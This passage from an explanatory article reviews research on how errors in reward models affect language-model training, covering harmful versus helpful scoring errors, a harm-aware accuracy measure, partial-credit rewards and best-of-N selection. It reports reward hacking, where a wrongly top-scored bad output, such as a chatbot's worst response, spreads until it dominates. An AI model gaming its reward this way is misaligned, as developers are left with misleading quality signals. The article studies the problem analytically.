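However, the error helps only later in training. Training on the true rewards quickly makes the mediocre output more common, so it gives a higher expected true reward at first. Training on the proxy overtakes it when both reach an expected true reward of about 0.7. This happens after about four fifths of the time the proxy needs to raise the best output's probability to 90%. A developer who stopped training before the crossover would do better without the error.

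Shang and colleagues prove that the delay has no upper limit. As the best output's initial probability p approaches zero, the time needed with the true rewards grows at least as fast as p^(−14/13), while the time needed with the proxy grows no faster than 1/p. The theorem requires a policy that already produces the mediocre output at least 80% of the time, so it doesn't strictly cover the example.

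The theory covers only a single prompt and a policy much simpler than a neural network, with no KL penalty. It also assumes that training calculates the exact effect of each change instead of estimating it from samples, but simulations with sampled outputs gave similar results.

The main theorem also assumes that outputs share no features, so that strengthening one does not directly strengthen or weaken another. If strengthening the mediocre output weakens the best one, the delay is longer and training may never reach the best output. If the two share features, rewarding the mediocre output can help training reach the best one, and when they are extremely similar, giving the mediocre output a middling score may even be necessary to get there.

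### Five kinds of error

Shang and colleagues use these results to sort errors by their effect on training.

| Error in the proxy | Effect |
|---|---|
| A bad output scores higher than the best one | Harmful: can lead to reward hacking |
| A bad output that is more common than the best one gets a middling score | Harmful: training can stall on it |
| An output gets a wrong score that is below the initial average | Usually harmless, unless it is the best output |
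| An output that the policy rarely produces gets a wrong score | Harmless if training is short enough |
| A mediocre output that is more common than the best one gets a low score | Helpful: can prevent a stall |

The result on rare outputs is consistent with the case of Gans's chatbot, whose worst response started at 2% and eventually replaced all the others, because the two differ in how long training lasts. A rare output has little influence while it stays rare, but if it has the highest score, enough training will make it common.

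The formal guarantee covers only errors about very rare outputs. If a proxy is wrong by 1 point about a single output, that output's initial probability must be below about one in a million to guarantee that the error changes the policy by at most 1 percentage point over one unit of training time. For two units, it must be below about one in 20 billion. In the example with the mediocre output, training on the proxy took about 14 units to raise the best output's probability to 90%. Rare errors may well be harmless for longer than the guarantee covers, but the theorem doesn't show this.

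### A measure that ignores harmless errors

Developers usually judge a reward model by its *ranking accuracy*. Each test example contains a preferred response and one or more worse ones, and the reward model passes if it gives the preferred response the highest score. Like Kendall tau, this measure gives every wrongly ordered pair the same weight.

Shang and colleagues propose *harm-aware accuracy*, which also passes an example if all the worse responses score below the average. The condition is

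highest score of a worse response < max(score of the preferred response, V),

where V is the average proxy reward of the language model's own responses to the same prompt. Suppose V is 0 and the preferred response scores −0.4. If the worse response scores −0.2, the reward model fails on ranking accuracy but passes on harm-aware accuracy, since neither response is likely to become more common. If the worse response scores 0.3, the reward model fails on both.

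This can be too lenient. An example still passes when the preferred response is the best one available and a below-average score keeps training from reaching it.

To compare the two measures, the researchers trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models and repeated every combination three times. A separate reward model stood in for the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy was usually better than ranking accuracy at predicting which reward models would produce the largest gains. But its correlation with those gains stayed below 0.4, and for one language model, OLMo, both measures correlated negatively with the gains. Giving more weight to responses the language model was likely to produce didn't consistently help.

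The reward model InternLM2-1.8B is an example of how much these measures miss. Its ranking accuracy was 82.8%, higher than that of seven of the other twelve models.

| Language model trained | Harm-aware accuracy of InternLM2 | Change in true reward | Change with the other 12 reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 89.2% | +0.220 | +0.238 to +0.374 |
| Llama 1B | 85.0% | −1.945 | +0.348 to +0.457 |
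| OLMo 1B | 85.4% | +0.281 | +0.212 to +0.275 |
| Qwen 1.7B | 83.2% | −0.969 | +2.011 to +2.257 |

The same reward model was the best of the 13 for OLMo and the worst for the other three models. Its harm-aware accuracy was almost the same for OLMo as for Llama 1B, even though training with it made Llama 1B much worse. This may be because both measures use a fixed set of test responses, while training can make other responses common. Shang and colleagues also note that rankings contain only coarse information about the true reward.

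### Should partly correct answers earn a reward?

The theory also applies to tasks where a program can check each part of an answer. Shang and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B prompts with two added instructions, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward function gave 0.5 for each instruction the model followed, while the other gave 1 if it followed both and 0 otherwise.

If the model was noticeably better at following one of the two instructions from the start, training with partial credit could lead it to follow only that one, while training with the all-or-nothing reward could lead it to follow both. If it was about equally good at both, either reward function tended to work. Experiments with a Llama and an OLMo model gave similar results.

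To see why, suppose a model follows only the easier of two instructions in 50% of its responses, both in 1% and neither in the rest, and treat each kind of response as a single output. If following one instruction earns a reward of 0.5 and following both earns 1, the average reward is 0.26. Training then strengthens the partly correct output at a rate of 0.12 and the fully correct one at 0.0074, about a sixteenth as fast. If the model earns a reward only for following both, training weakens the partly correct output.

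Partial credit is an error if only fully correct answers are useful to the designer, because it gives a middling score to a bad output. If partly correct answers have some value, the all-or-nothing reward is inaccurate instead, but its error can be helpful.

The all-or-nothing reward was also unreliable. In the main experiment, it taught the model to follow both instructions in about half the runs and neither in the rest. When the model rarely follows both instructions at first, the result depends on whether it happens to do so often enough during training. For some other pairs of instructions, partial credit taught both quickly even though one was much easier at first, while the all-or-nothing reward sometimes taught neither. Shang and colleagues cite earlier work that began with partial credit and then switched to all-or-nothing rewards. When the model almost never gave a fully correct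 answer at the start, this worked better than using all-or-nothing rewards throughout.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a similar problem in mathematics. If part of the reward is for formatting the answer correctly, a model that can't yet solve the problems will quickly learn the format but still give wrong answers.

### Later work on errors at the top

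Errors in the highest scores also matter when a system shows the best-scoring of N sampled answers instead of training the model. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express the expected true reward as

∫₀¹ Q(u) × N × u^(N−1) du,

where Q(u) is the average true reward of answers that score higher than a share u of all answers. The larger N is, the more the result depends on the very top of the scores. With 64 samples, about half of the answers shown come from the top 1%. An error that affects only the top 1% of scores can change the expected true reward by at most 4% of its range with four samples, but by up to 63% with 100. A larger N therefore has much the same effect as a weaker penalty in training.

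They also examined 13 reward models on five kinds of task with checkable answers, or 65 combinations. In six of these, all of which involved writing code, the answers in the top eighth of scores were correct less often than average. In four of the six, choosing among more answers clearly reduced the share of chosen answers that were correct, by between 6 and 17 percentage points with 32 samples. Serious errors at the top of the scores therefore occurred but were uncommon in these data.

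Ordinary ranking accuracy was also a better predictor in Gui and colleagues' results than in the training experiments. They tested whether a measure based only on the top scores could predict when limiting the number of samples would help. This measure ranked a case where the limit helped above one where it didn't 98.3% of the time, compared with 97.2% for ranking accuracy, a difference that was not statistically significant. Ranking accuracy may work better here because sampling chooses from the kinds of answer on which the researchers measured it, whereas training changes the answers.

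*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a way to prevent stalls without changing the scores. Ordinary training raises the average reward, while this method raises the logarithm of the probability of reaching each possible reward threshold, which gives more weight to thresholds the policy rarely reaches. In the example with rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the best output's probability rises from the start, even with the true rewards. But a bad output with the highest score would gain influence in the same way, so this method depends even more than ordinary training on the top scores being right.

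### How reward functions compare with menus

The results on reward functions partly match Song and colleagues' results on menus. In both cases, errors at the top do harm, while some errors lower down help by weakening a strong rival to the best option.

The reasons differ, though. A noisy user gains because a weaker rival is easier to reject. Policy gradient favours the mediocre output because the policy already produces it more often than the best one, not because of an error in telling the two apart. Giving the mediocre output a low score keeps training from being diverted towards it.

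The benefits also differ. A well-chosen misaligned menu helps a noisy user make better choices on average for as long as they use it. In the main theorem on training, the error in the reward only saves time, because the true reward eventually leads to the best output too. Saving time can still affect the final result, because developers have to stop training at some point.

A KL penalty complicates this slightly. In the example with the mediocre output, with a λ of 0.2, a policy fully trained on the true reward has an expected true reward of 0.84, while one fully trained on the proxy has almost 1. But the proxy achieves this by moving the policy further from where it started, and training on the true reward with a weaker penalty would work just as well.

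The best ranking for a menu could be a bad reward function. For a noisy user who values only the best of four options, the best target is (1, 4, 3, 2), which puts the worst option second. A reward function with this order would give a bad output the second-highest score, and training could stall on that output if the model produced it often. Removing a strong rival from a fixed-length menu means showing another option in its place, whereas in training the designer can lower a mediocre output's score without raising any other.

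The two cases can also call for opposite treatment of the same option. If we rescale the rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1 to run from 0 to 1, the mediocre output is worth 0.9. A Mallows user with an accuracy of 1 who chooses between two of four options does better with a weak rival to the best option only if the second-best option is worth less than 0.69. This user should therefore see the mediocre option, even though a reward function that scores it too low can make training much faster.

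The effect of a reward error on training depends on which outputs the model already produces and which features they share, just as the best menu depends on which options a user confuses. A developer can estimate how often a model produces an output by sampling from it before training, if the output isn't too rare. It is much harder for a streaming service to estimate how often a user mistakes a worse film for a better one.
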